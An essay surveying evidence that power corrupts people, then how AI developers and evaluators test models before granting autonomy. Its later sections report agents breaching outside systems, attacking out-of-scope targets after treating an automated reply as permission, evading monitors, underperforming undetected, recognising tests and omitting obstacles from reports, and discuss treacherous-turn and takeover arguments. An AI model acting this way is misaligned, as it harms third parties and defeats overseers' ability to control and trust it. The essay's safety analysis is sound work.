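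The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes the other experiment, in which researchers told all 206 participants that they had the best leadership score. They told half that they would be the boss in a group task, with control over subordinates and rewards, and the other half that they would share control equally. Among people with high testosterone, the prospective bosses gave more narcissistic answers to a questionnaire, particularly about what they felt entitled to. Flattery can't explain the difference, since everyone received the same praise. But a change measured within one session may fade within hours.

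### Three minutes of feeling powerful

Many experiments on power ask people to remember having power instead of giving them any. Participants spend a few minutes writing about a time when they had power over somebody, and researchers compare them with people who wrote about something ordinary. Psychologists call this priming. One pair of researchers reported that such an exercise made people better at golf putting and darts. Another team repeated the golf task and ran similar ones, with 603 participants in total, and found almost no effect.

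Another study of power, on how it affects people with mixed feelings about a decision, has also failed to replicate. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *From Power to Inaction*, lists one failed attempt to repeat the study, from a 2023 collection of student projects. One failure could be chance, but social priming studies in general have a worse record. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* found that none of 52 close replications by teams without any of the original researchers produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

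Supporters of priming cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues, who pooled many studies and concluded that the effect is real. The supporters think researchers should now work out how it happens. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a critique on a blog about the reliability of psychological research, objects that averaging biased studies does not remove their bias. If twenty laboratories test an effect that doesn't exist and only the one with a lucky result publishes, a reviewer who averages the published results will find an effect. This objection seems right to me as a point about method, and the independent replications suggest that it matters here.

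The failures cast much more doubt on findings about people's sense of power, including the result on moral identity, than on the money games, in which leaders actually controlled other people's pay. But even these games gave students of about twenty-one only small sums and at most a few hours of authority, with no risk of getting caught. Because the researchers assigned power at random, the games also can't show how people behave with power after spending years trying to get it.

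### What the guards at Stanford had been told

The most famous experiment on power is even weaker evidence. In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo paid 24 young men to act as randomly assigned guards and prisoners in a basement at Stanford University. He had planned to run the experiment for two weeks but stopped after six days because guards were humiliating prisoners and several prisoners had become extremely distressed. Zimbardo concluded that the role of guard had made ordinary people cruel.

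For *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Thibault Le Texier went through the experiment's archives and interviewed participants. He found that the people running the experiment had helped shape the guards' behavior. Zimbardo had told the guards beforehand how to make prisoners feel powerless. Many of the prison's rules came from a student who had tried out a similar prison in a dormitory and then served as the warden. When one guard held back, the warden urged him to be tougher and told him the results would help reform real prisons.

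Zimbardo replied that the guards had devised many of the cruelties themselves. They may have, but guards who knew what the experimenters hoped to see were partly obeying them. The guards also had superiors in the next room who approved of harshness, so the experiment is a poor guide to how people behave when they have no superiors.

By Zimbardo's own account, some guards were cruel, some were strict but fair, and some did the prisoners small favours. The volunteers may also not have been typical. In 2007 Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland placed newspaper advertisements for a psychological study, and mentioned prison life in only some of them. People who answered the prison version scored higher on aggression, authoritarianism and narcissism, and lower on empathy, than those who answered the other. Such self-selection might explain why so many guards took to the role, but it could not explain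 why guards behaved differently from prisoners, because the roles were assigned at random.

### Politicians who barely won

Elections also sometimes assign power almost at random. Candidates for India's state assemblies must declare their assets, and *The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) uses these declarations to test whether winners grew rich faster than runners-up. According to the Association for Democratic Reforms in India, the study covers pairs of candidates who ran against each other in two successive elections, so both declared their wealth at the beginning and end of the winner's term.

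Winners' assets grew 3 to 5 percent a year faster than those of runners-up. Over a five-year term, a winner would end up roughly 15 to 25 percent richer than a runner-up who started with the same amount. According to ADR, Rikhil Bhavnani separately estimated a gap of 4 to 6 percent.

The gap between winners and losers remained even in close elections. If a few hundred votes separate two candidates, rain in one town could have reversed the result, so narrow winners and narrow losers should on average be equally greedy and equally good at business. Holding office therefore seems to have made the difference, though candidates report their own wealth and may conceal some of it.

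The comparison rules out the idea that voters merely chose people who were going to get rich anyway. It doesn't show whether office changed them, because the losers may have been just as willing to profit from a seat but had no chance to. The average gap could also come from small gains by nearly every winner or from very large gains by a few, and the second would better fit Caro's view that power reveals people. Winners gained more in the more corrupt states and when they became ministers, which suggests that opportunity matters, although corrupt states may also elect greedier people.

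Evidence from the United States supports the incentive hypothesis more directly. In *The Control of Politicians in Normal Times and Times of Crisis*, Querubin and Snyder used census records to compare people who narrowly won or lost their first race for Congress between 1850 and 1880. Winners gained unusual wealth in the first half of the 1860s, during the Civil War, but not in the other periods. Querubin and Snyder suggest this happened because government spending had suddenly risen while newspapers and other watchdogs were paying less attention to congressmen. If a seat in Congress by itself made people greedy, we would expect winners to have gained unusual wealth in the 1850s and 1870s too, unless good supervision kept them from acting on their greed.

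Supervision can also change who stays in politics. *Financial disclosure and political selection* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2019) uses the staggered timing of Indian state elections, which meant that disclosure rules reached some politicians earlier than others. After incumbents had to disclose their wealth, the share who left rose by 13 percentage points, and those who remained were more likely to win. Some of those who left may have been honest but disliked publicity. But if many had something to hide, the earlier comparison probably understates the profits of office, because it includes only politicians who ran again.

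### Who wants a government job

Officials may also differ from other people before they have any power. Researchers in India and Denmark measured dishonesty among students and found opposite patterns.

Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, asked 669 students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, and paid them more for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but about a third reported totals that an honest person would reach only about once in a hundred attempts. Students with above-median totals were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job.

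To test whether the game predicted behaviour at work, Hanna and Wang gave it to 165 government nurses, with sweets as the prize. Investigators had already made surprise visits to the nurses' health centres over more than two years. Nurses with above-median totals were 7.5 percentage points more likely to have been absent when they should have been working. Their totals did not predict whether the doctor at the same centre was absent, so badly run centres alone do not explain the result. Nurses' answers to direct questions about bribery and getting ahead did not predict which of them skipped work.

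An honesty test that works better than asking people about bribery would be very useful to vetters. However, the nurses played the game after the visits, so the study shows that those who cheated had already missed more work. It does not show that the game would have identified them before they were hired. Nurses who had worked for the government longer also reported higher totals. Government work may have made them less honest, or honest nurses may have left sooner.

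Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2019), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, studied 862 students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen. The students thought of a number, watched a die roll on a screen, and then reported whether they had guessed correctly. They did this 40 times and earned money for each correct guess. An honest person should be right about one time in six, so if someone claims *Y* correct guesses, the estimated share of rolls on which they cheated is

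6/5 × (*Y*/40 − 1/6)

A student who claimed 20 correct guesses would have an estimated cheating rate of 40 percent. Barfort and colleagues estimate that 14 to 17 percent of students hardly cheated and 17 to 23 percent cheated almost every time. The students had identical incentives and no fear of discovery, so these are large differences in something like *c*. Such differences are hard to reconcile with the idea that people are much the same and only incentives matter.

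Danish students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the rest. Pay seems to be one reason, since dishonest students cared more about money and private employers in Denmark pay better. When the researchers asked students to choose between jobs at hypothetical salaries, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest ones. A government that raises officials' salaries to discourage bribery might therefore hire more dishonest people.

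In India, the chance to take bribes may make a government job more attractive to dishonest people. That would explain the opposite results, but India and Denmark differ in many other ways. Both teams also asked students what jobs they wanted but did not follow them into those jobs. Still, the results are a reason not to blame office for everything officials do, because a corrupt ministry may have attracted people who were already dishonest.

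### Decades at the top

Experimenters cannot give someone control of a country for thirty years. Participants in the money games also knew they would go back to being students that afternoon, whereas a dictator may expect to die in office or be killed on leaving it.

Historians can follow rulers over decades, and many seem to get worse. But rulers who last long enough to study are unusual, since a gentler one might have lost power early. Their incentives also keep changing, because repression gives them more to lose. So a ruler could become crueller and more reckless every year without any change of character. Successors who turned bad soon after taking power, such as Commodus, are just as hard to interpret.

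In 2009, the physician and former British foreign secretary David Owen and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson made the best-known case that power changes people. They proposed that holding great power for a long time, with few constraints, can produce a "hubris syndrome" of overconfidence and contempt for advice, which usually fades after the person leaves office. The fading is evidence of change, because lifelong arrogance would persist. But they judged presidents and prime ministers from biographies, already knowing how each leader's time in office had turned out, and a former leader who seems humbler may just have fewer chances to be arrogant.

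The risk in choosing a ruler does not depend entirely on whether power changes people or reveals them. The money games and the Civil War congressmen suggest that conduct can worsen quickly when power brings more to gain or less supervision, even among people who recently endorsed better behaviour. The dice games suggest that people also differ a good deal before they have any power, so it is still worth trying to choose well. None of this evidence can show whether thirty years of absolute power would ruin someone who had resisted its temptations for the first five.

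## How AI systems are judged before they are given more autonomy

A company that builds an AI system can run copies of it through thousands of invented situations, tempt them to misbehave, and read a record of each step they took. Marcus Aurelius could not test Commodus this way. The systems are mostly large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and then from practicing tasks. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools and sometimes the internet. Its autonomy is how much it may do, and with what access, without a person approving each step.

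Leading developers publish policies on when a model is too dangerous to release or keep training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests models, found that developers commit to testing for dangerous abilities during training and both before and after release. They also set conditions for halting training or release if their safeguards prove inadequate. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its policy the Preparedness Framework.

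### Testing what a model can do

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached this level. By 1 September it had run more tests and concluded, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra was its first model to do so.

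The Critical label describes what a model can do, not how it will behave. The nuclear reliability program labels jobs "critical" on the same principle, and in both systems the label determines how much checking follows.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found ways to break into both.

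A model that is able to pass a test can still fail it because it lacks time or good tools, or because it refuses to try. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured ability. In its biology tests, OpenAI tries to correct for refusals by counting them as successes, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. This gives an upper bound on what the model could have done.

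Outside evaluators repeat some of this work. The security company Irregular judged in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that offensive use of the model could threaten real systems, but that the abilities it observed did not extend to fully hardened targets. AISI later tested the same model on a hardened simulated company network. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

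The two results could both be correct, since AISI's network had no human defenders and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But anyone who had taken Irregular's finding as the limit of Astra's ability had reason to reconsider in December.

### Testing how a model behaves

Tests of conduct measure what a model does when it could break a rule. OpenAI created its best-known example after its agents escaped a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that test, some of them impossible, and added a honeypot, a forbidden shortcut left within reach. A model that could not solve a task honestly could still try to get the answer by attacking the surrounding security systems.

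GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56 percent of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. An impossible task suits such a test because it gives the model a motive to cheat. Honesty on a task the model can solve is weaker evidence, like a cashier's honesty in a shop where the owner counts the till every night.

In another test, an automatic reviewer blocks an action the model tries to take. The model passes if it stops or looks for a safer method, and fails if it retries much the same action or gets around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. Later system cards, the test reports that developers publish with a model, list further tests of conduct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for example, covers whether the models obey restrictions, respect warnings and avoid deceiving users.

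OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 tasks of the kind its own staff give its coding agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol. Most ordinary work offers little reason to misbehave, so even this large, realistic sample is weaker evidence of how the models respond to rare temptations than its size suggests. *Safety overview* also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its chain of thought, the working notes a model produces before it acts. If the flags depended partly on those notes, their number could have fallen without an equal improvement in conduct.

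AISI tested Astra before its release and got a much less reassuring result. It put the model in a simulated security exercise and recorded whether it attacked software outside the exercise by planting harmful code that other people would go on to use. AISI announced on 28 September that Astra did this sort of thing more often than earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates, which rank Astra and Sol in the opposite order from OpenAI's honeypot:

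| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's honeypot: tried to take the forbidden shortcut | 0% | 56% |
| AISI's simulation: completed an out-of-scope attack | 29.2% | 6.3% |

An older model, GPT-5.5, completed no such attacks. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity, so none of its figures apply to ordinary use.

A difference in ability may explain part of the gap in AISI's results. Suppose both models are equally willing to attack and start an attack in 30 percent of runs, but Sol finishes one in five of its attacks and Astra nearly all of them. Their completion rates would then be 6 percent and almost 30 percent. Ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because AISI found that Astra more often engaged in a range of unsanctioned activity, including deceiving software developers.

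Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack on simulated targets outside them, so the vague reply may not fully explain its behaviour.

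The ranking most likely reversed because the two tests offered different temptations. OpenAI had trained Astra with particular attention to restrictions and scope, and had built its honeypot around one known failure. Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of failure without learning to respect limits in general. One test would also have been too little to judge Titus Vinius, who was honest in Gaul but was suspected of stealing at a dinner.

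Very low failure rates are also harder to interpret when an agent does a great deal of work. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI released to selected partners, stayed within bounds 99.93 percent of the time in a version of the honeypot test, up from 94.49 percent for its predecessor. The failure rate fell from about one in 18 attempts to one in 1,400. At the later rate, a million equally tempting real tasks would still produce about 700 failures. Few real tasks are as tempting as the honeypot, so the true number should be much lower, but nobody knows by how much.

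### When the model suspects a test

Another weakness of all these tests of conduct is that the model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Researchers usually measure this by counting how often a model's chain of thought mentions the possibility. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported with OpenAI that the share of chains of thought mentioning it had risen from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over one experimental training run. They also found that models took more covert actions when they were less aware of being tested.

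The 2025 study was an early reading on an experimental model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's November 2026 system card, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says the card reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. He considered GPT-6 Astra already highly aware, though the model sometimes didn't mention it. The direction is the same as in the 2025 study, but the models and tests differ, so we can't draw a single trend line through the results.

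A model can work out where it is from small clues. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent into a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and took steps to hide who owned the sandbox. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model recognises 80 percent of tests and always behaves well when it does, but breaks the rules 20 percent of the time when it sees no sign of a test. Evaluators will record a failure rate of 4 percent, but the rate will be 20 percent in real work that the model recognises as real. If the next version recognises 95 percent of tests and is otherwise identical, its recorded rate will fall to 1 percent and it will look four times safer.

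Evaluators could correct for the effect of a model recognising tests if they knew how often it did so, but counting the times it mentions being tested gives only a minimum. OpenAI found that Astra controls what appears in its chain of thought better than Sol did. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring in tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. A model that mentions its suspicions less often would seem less aware of tests, even if it recognised them just as often.

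A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave better. AISI named such awareness as the main limitation of its own simulation. The model might have held back if it suspected a test of its obedience, but if it thought the targets were imaginary, it might have attacked them more freely than real ones, as players in a war game do. AISI concluded from the transcripts and earlier incidents only that Astra might possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

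GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's conduct tests. Mowshowitz argues that because tests become more misleading as models improve, equal scores mean developers are losing ground. This is plausible, but depends on how much the tests improved in the meantime. In September OpenAI (2026) updated some of the tests and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions to that model's system card.

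### Widening access by steps

Because tests done in advance are imperfect, developers also extend access gradually. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants Claude to have. In it, Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases. For now, it asks Claude to put a very high priority on not undermining human oversight. The constitution includes no scale for measuring trust and no score that would qualify Claude for a particular freedom.

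In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng and colleagues proposed five levels based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can only watch and stop it. They say the designer can choose the level separately from the agent's ability, so a very capable agent could still have to ask before acting. They also suggest certificates stating the highest level at which a particular agent may work. Such a certificate would resemble a security clearance in form, but its reliability would depend on the tests used to issue it.

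OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations had access first and paying ChatGPT users followed within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and a wider programme for defenders was to follow. The American government had asked for a staggered release of the previous generation, GPT-5.6, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

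Staging of this kind mostly vets the users. It keeps a dangerous tool away from people who might misuse it, and gives the developer time to notice problems while few people are affected. The model doesn't necessarily start with less autonomy, since a trusted security company may give an agent more freedom than a casual user would. An existing model can also gain autonomy after its release. On 29 September, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's system card about "always-on agents" that run on it.

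OpenAI controls the model's own access more directly inside the company. After the Hugging Face incident, it introduced stricter isolation and a blocking evaluation, a set of conduct tests that a new model must pass before staff may use it internally. The evaluation is the nearest equivalent to the interview and file review that precede certification for nuclear work. Testing at this stage matters because a model can do harm before it is released to the public.

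After release, OpenAI monitors every use of Astra in which the model operates tools. Automated classifiers check its reasoning and actions, and stop any task that looks unauthorised. In some products, the user can then review the action and let the task continue. Stopping a task is a little like suspending someone from nuclear duty, since both happen before anyone has proved misconduct, though an agent's suspension may last only minutes. Withdrawing a whole model is closer to decertification.

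Monitors work less well if models can hide their reasoning. OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI said it would not tolerate further decline without new ways to verify that models remain aligned, meaning they act as their developers intend. Ten weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. OpenAI had added other checks by then, but Mowshowitz thought they would not be enough "if it mattered most".

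Some researchers want developers to assemble all this evidence into a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that safety-critical industries have long used them. Officials who grant security clearances usually search for reasons to refuse, whereas a safety case requires the developer to explain why the evidence is good enough. Critics can then challenge a particular step, such as the assumption that the model mistook the honeypot for real work.

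### How the problems of 2026 came to light

Several models reached real outside systems in 2026, and most of the known cases happened during tests. Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, and some give it access to the live internet to make the test realistic. They therefore give the model some power before they know whether it is safe to do so. OpenAI concluded from later testing that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

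That incident first became public when Hugging Face disclosed that autonomous agents had breached its systems, not through vetting or OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. It then paused some of its training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer, until it had set stricter security requirements.

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A mistake in setting up an outside company's test environment had left it connected to the internet, so the models had internet access that nobody had decided to grant. The Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April. Anthropic eventually identified the breaches, but no check had stopped the models at the time.

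AISI had an incident of its own that summer while comparing an old simulated network with a new one. It ran seven models on the two networks 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, an agent acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* counts 19 separate actions and reports that AISI knew of no real-world harm.

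The instructions had named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not. But OpenAI reports that AISI had not told the agents how they could use the open internet, and that AISI identified this as a possible cause. Unclear instructions are a partial excuse, as they would be for a new employee, though most employees would know not to attack strangers without being told. AISI discovered the problem through monitoring, by examining its own runs. It also had some luck, because the exercise was meant to compare two networks, not to test conduct.

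OpenAI described another case in July. It had withdrawn a model designed for long tasks from internal use, and later restored limited access with monitoring. Staff already had the model when problems appeared, so any earlier assessment had not prevented them. The limited access let the company keep learning about the model from real work at less risk.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of vetting that worked before an AI system was given more autonomy. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected to release the model in October but dropped the plan after internal tests. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. The decision is more credible than a statement of principle because OpenAI gave up a release that customers were waiting for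 while it was competing closely with Anthropic.

OpenAI also temporarily paused training of its most capable models that autumn. By 17 November it had resumed training with the models cut off from the internet, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra that day, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). One complaint about the shelved model still partly applied to the new one. According to its system card, GPT-6.2 Astra is more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when it describes its work to users.

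## Whether the human record is a precedent for AI systems

Developers who test a model, widen its access by steps and withdraw it when problems appear are doing roughly what armies and governments have long done with people. The human record would support this practice if three claims were true:

1. Institutions have entrusted people with great power after judging them in lesser roles, and the results have been tolerable.
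2. Vetting deserves a good part of the credit.
3. What made vetting work for people also holds for AI systems, or has a substitute.

If vetting works for people, comparable vetting could justify giving AI systems greater autonomy. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, of Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, come close to arguing this in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026). They urge the American government to deal with untrustworthy AI models as it has "successfully done" with untrustworthy staff. Yet their examples of such staff include Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence official who hid his spying for decades.

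### What the human record can support

The results have ranged from tolerable to terrible, depending on the office. As far as anyone knows, the great majority of people with security clearances never betray a secret, and no certified member of a nuclear crew has launched a weapon without authority. Rulers with nobody above them have done much worse. The Thirty, Nero, Commodus and Stalin all killed people they could not have harmed from a lesser post. Because the good results come mainly from offices where someone else could stop the holder, we can't infer much from them about unchecked power.

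It is harder to show that vetting deserves the credit. No published study seems to show that clearance decisions are correct, and nobody can separate the effect of screening nuclear crews from that of coded locks and the two-person rule. European elites deposed fewer monarchs when the crown went to the eldest son, whom nobody vetted. The dice games suggest that people differ in honesty before they hold office, so careful vetting probably achieves something, but no one knows how much.

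A developer who cites the nuclear record has to copy the locks and the paired crews as well as the screening, because nobody has measured how much the screening contributed to that record.

### Lear, Bob and the eight-year-old

Some doubt that any test in a lesser role can show how an AI system would use supreme power, however well such tests have worked on people. Holden Karnofsky calls this the "King Lear problem" in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He asks how you can test what an AI system will do when it is no longer being tested. An AI system may behave well while people can modify it or shut it down. Later, AI systems might be numerous and capable enough to take control, and nobody can safely create that situation to see what they would do.

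Karnofsky distinguishes the Lear problem from the "Lance Armstrong problem", named after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while hiding his drug use. A better drug test could have caught Armstrong because he was already doping. An AI system with a Lear problem may have nothing to hide yet, in which case a better test of its present conduct would not detect the problem.

He also describes Volkswagen's diesel engines, which turned on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests and released up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. Regulators could test the cars on the road and work out how they cheated. Nobody should run the equivalent test on an AI system that might take over the world, and such a system is much harder to understand than an engine.

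Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine testing a human candidate for power in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. You are considering making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, so you first make him mock dictator of your town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and can beat him up or deny him the bigger job. As dictator of the country, he could order the army to intimidate parliament, an option he didn't have in the town.

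A longer or larger trial may not help, because Bob could run a hundred towns without ever having an army that would obey him against parliament. Bob would at least be the same person in office as in the trial, but Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI system may change between the two, as it becomes more capable or builds successors.

Karnofsky also quotes an analogy by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire someone to run it and make the decisions a parent would, using only an interview or work trial that the child designs. The applicants include saints, who want to help; sycophants, who want to please the child in the short run; and schemers, who want the money and power. All three kinds would make a good impression at the interview.

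Cotra's example adds a judge who understands less than the candidates do, an eight-year-old who can't tell a sound merger from a ruinous one, whereas Bob's neighbours could recognise a rigged election. Her example also shows that a sycophantic candidate can do great harm without planning to deceive anyone. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) cites research that found sycophantic tendencies in nearly all the mainstream models of the time. These tendencies probably result from training models to give answers that people approve of.

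Together, these examples make a strong case for caution about trials. A trial leaves out the condition that matters most, a real chance to take control. The candidate may realise that it is a trial, or may change before taking office. The judge may also not understand what the candidate is doing. An employer can usually learn from a bad appointment and choose better next time, but someone who gives supreme power to the wrong candidate may never get to choose again.

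### What examiners can do with an AI system

Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI system with bad goals would behave well while it was weak, because that is how it would get released. He uses this idea, the "treacherous turn", to answer the proposal to confine a system, watch it for a long time and release it only if it behaves well. The philosopher John Danaher, who analysed the book, called that proposal the safety-test objection to Bostrom's warnings.

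Danaher pointed out that if good behaviour is never evidence of good intentions, as this answer implies, no observation could reassure us about an AI system. He compared Bostrom to religious thinkers who say that God may have reasons we cannot see for permitting evil, so no amount of suffering counts against God's goodness. He thought this might either discredit the warnings or give people another reason to take them seriously.

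Under Bayes' rule, good behaviour is worthless as evidence only if an untrustworthy system would be as likely to behave well as a trustworthy one. That may be true of a system that recognises every test, but it was not true of GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed more than half of OpenAI's honeypot tests. The possibility of a treacherous turn is therefore a reason to ask how often a system that meant harm would fail each test.

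Developers can try to measure how often examiners catch untrustworthy models by training some models to be untrustworthy and having the examiners assess them. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which researchers trained models to behave differently on a certain date, and some of the deception survived training meant to remove it. Suppose examiners catch 40 of 50 such models and pass every honest one. If they initially think a new model has a 5 percent chance of being untrustworthy, and it passes, the chance falls to about 1 percent. But models that became untrustworthy without being deliberately trained to may hide it better. If examiners would catch only a fifth of those, the chance falls only to about 4 percent.

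Examiners can also copy a model and run it through 10,000 simulated terms of office, far more than any human candidate could serve. If it never misbehaves, the rule of three puts its failure rate in situations like those below 3 in 10,000. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney, 2025) proposes a setting in which the AI has subordinates. A household robot would share a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that keeps breaking down and a simulated pet, and researchers would watch how it treated them. The test is meant to detect a kind of advanced intelligence, and an AI passes only if it uses the weaker agents for its own ends. A pass would therefore be no reason to trust it. But researchers could use the same household to study how a model behaves towards agents that can't resist it.

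The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a fuller reply to the sceptics in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025). He agrees that developers must use an AI's behaviour in safe situations to predict how it will act in dangerous ones, where it has a real chance of taking control, and that they can't try again if they are wrong. But he argues that people can sometimes make this sort of prediction. For example, he is confident that his friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, even though Bob has never had one.

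In a September 2025 talk, he imagines this Bob with a gun, and admits that Bob also doesn't want to go to prison. Bob with a gun still faces the police and courts, whereas the other Bob, as dictator, would control them. We can often predict how someone we know will respond to a new temptation, but it is harder when they also could not be punished for giving in.

Carlsmith divides the problem into four steps. Developers must get the AI to follow instructions in safe situations, make sure it isn't faking, rule out other reasons it might behave differently in dangerous situations, and give it instructions that forbid seizing power. He considers ruling out faking the hardest step and writing the instructions the easiest. All four steps have to succeed, so if each had an independent 90 percent chance, the plan would work about 66 percent of the time.

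Carlsmith uses an example about American football fans to explain how developers might study a change of situation. In his example, an AI can press a button throughout its training to get more computing power, which would help with almost any task, but developers teach it not to. The AI has never encountered a fan of the Miami Dolphins. To predict whether it will press the button when it encounters one, developers can also keep fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of its training, then introduce them one team at a time. If the AI doesn't press the button with any of these fans, it very probably won't press it with Dolphins fans either, provided that it isn't trying to mislead anyone. Carlsmith concedes that a real chance to seize power may differ from every test by much more than one team's fans differ from another's.

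Researchers could try to make an AI believe that it has such a chance, as the duke in *Measure for Measure* did with Angelo. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this works only on an AI weak enough to be fooled. They argue that a cleverer one would see real options, perhaps including a weapon or an escape route that it had built and understood in detail. Carlsmith doesn't think developers can count on the trick either, though he suggests they might make it more convincing by directly altering the AI's internal picture of the world.

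Researchers can already find and change some of what a model represents internally. When they strengthened a pattern representing the Golden Gate Bridge in one of Anthropic's Claude models, the model began connecting every subject to the bridge. An adjudicator can't do anything similar to an applicant for a clearance. Developers also have records of how they trained a model, which are far more complete than any file on a person's upbringing. But researchers understand only part of what they find inside a model, and Yudkowsky and Soares add that lessons from today's systems may not hold for a more capable one. If developers train a model until a lie detector stops going off, they may teach it to beat the detector.

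Carlsmith expects developers to test AI systems far more thoroughly than anyone has ever tested a person. He thinks it may not be very hard to trust an AI of roughly human ability more than we would trust a human to turn down a chance to take over the world. This is plausible, but he also says we shouldn't offer a human that chance. An AI system could therefore do better than any human candidate and still not be safe enough.

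### Where AI candidates differ from human ones

Examiners are people, so before they open a file they already know, for example, that debt is frightening and that most parents love their children. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to have strange motives that happened to produce good results in training. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replies that models learn from human writing, so they understand ideas such as honesty early in their development. He also argues that an AI doesn't need human motives to refuse to seize power, just as image-recognition software can be reliable enough to use even though it misidentifies some pictures that no person would.

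Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic but was writing for himself, still accepts that strange motives make an AI's conduct in new situations harder to predict. He also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on a strange, smarter-than-human AI to turn down power. The lack of a shared nature therefore counts against using the human record as a precedent, though less than it would if models had learned nothing from people.

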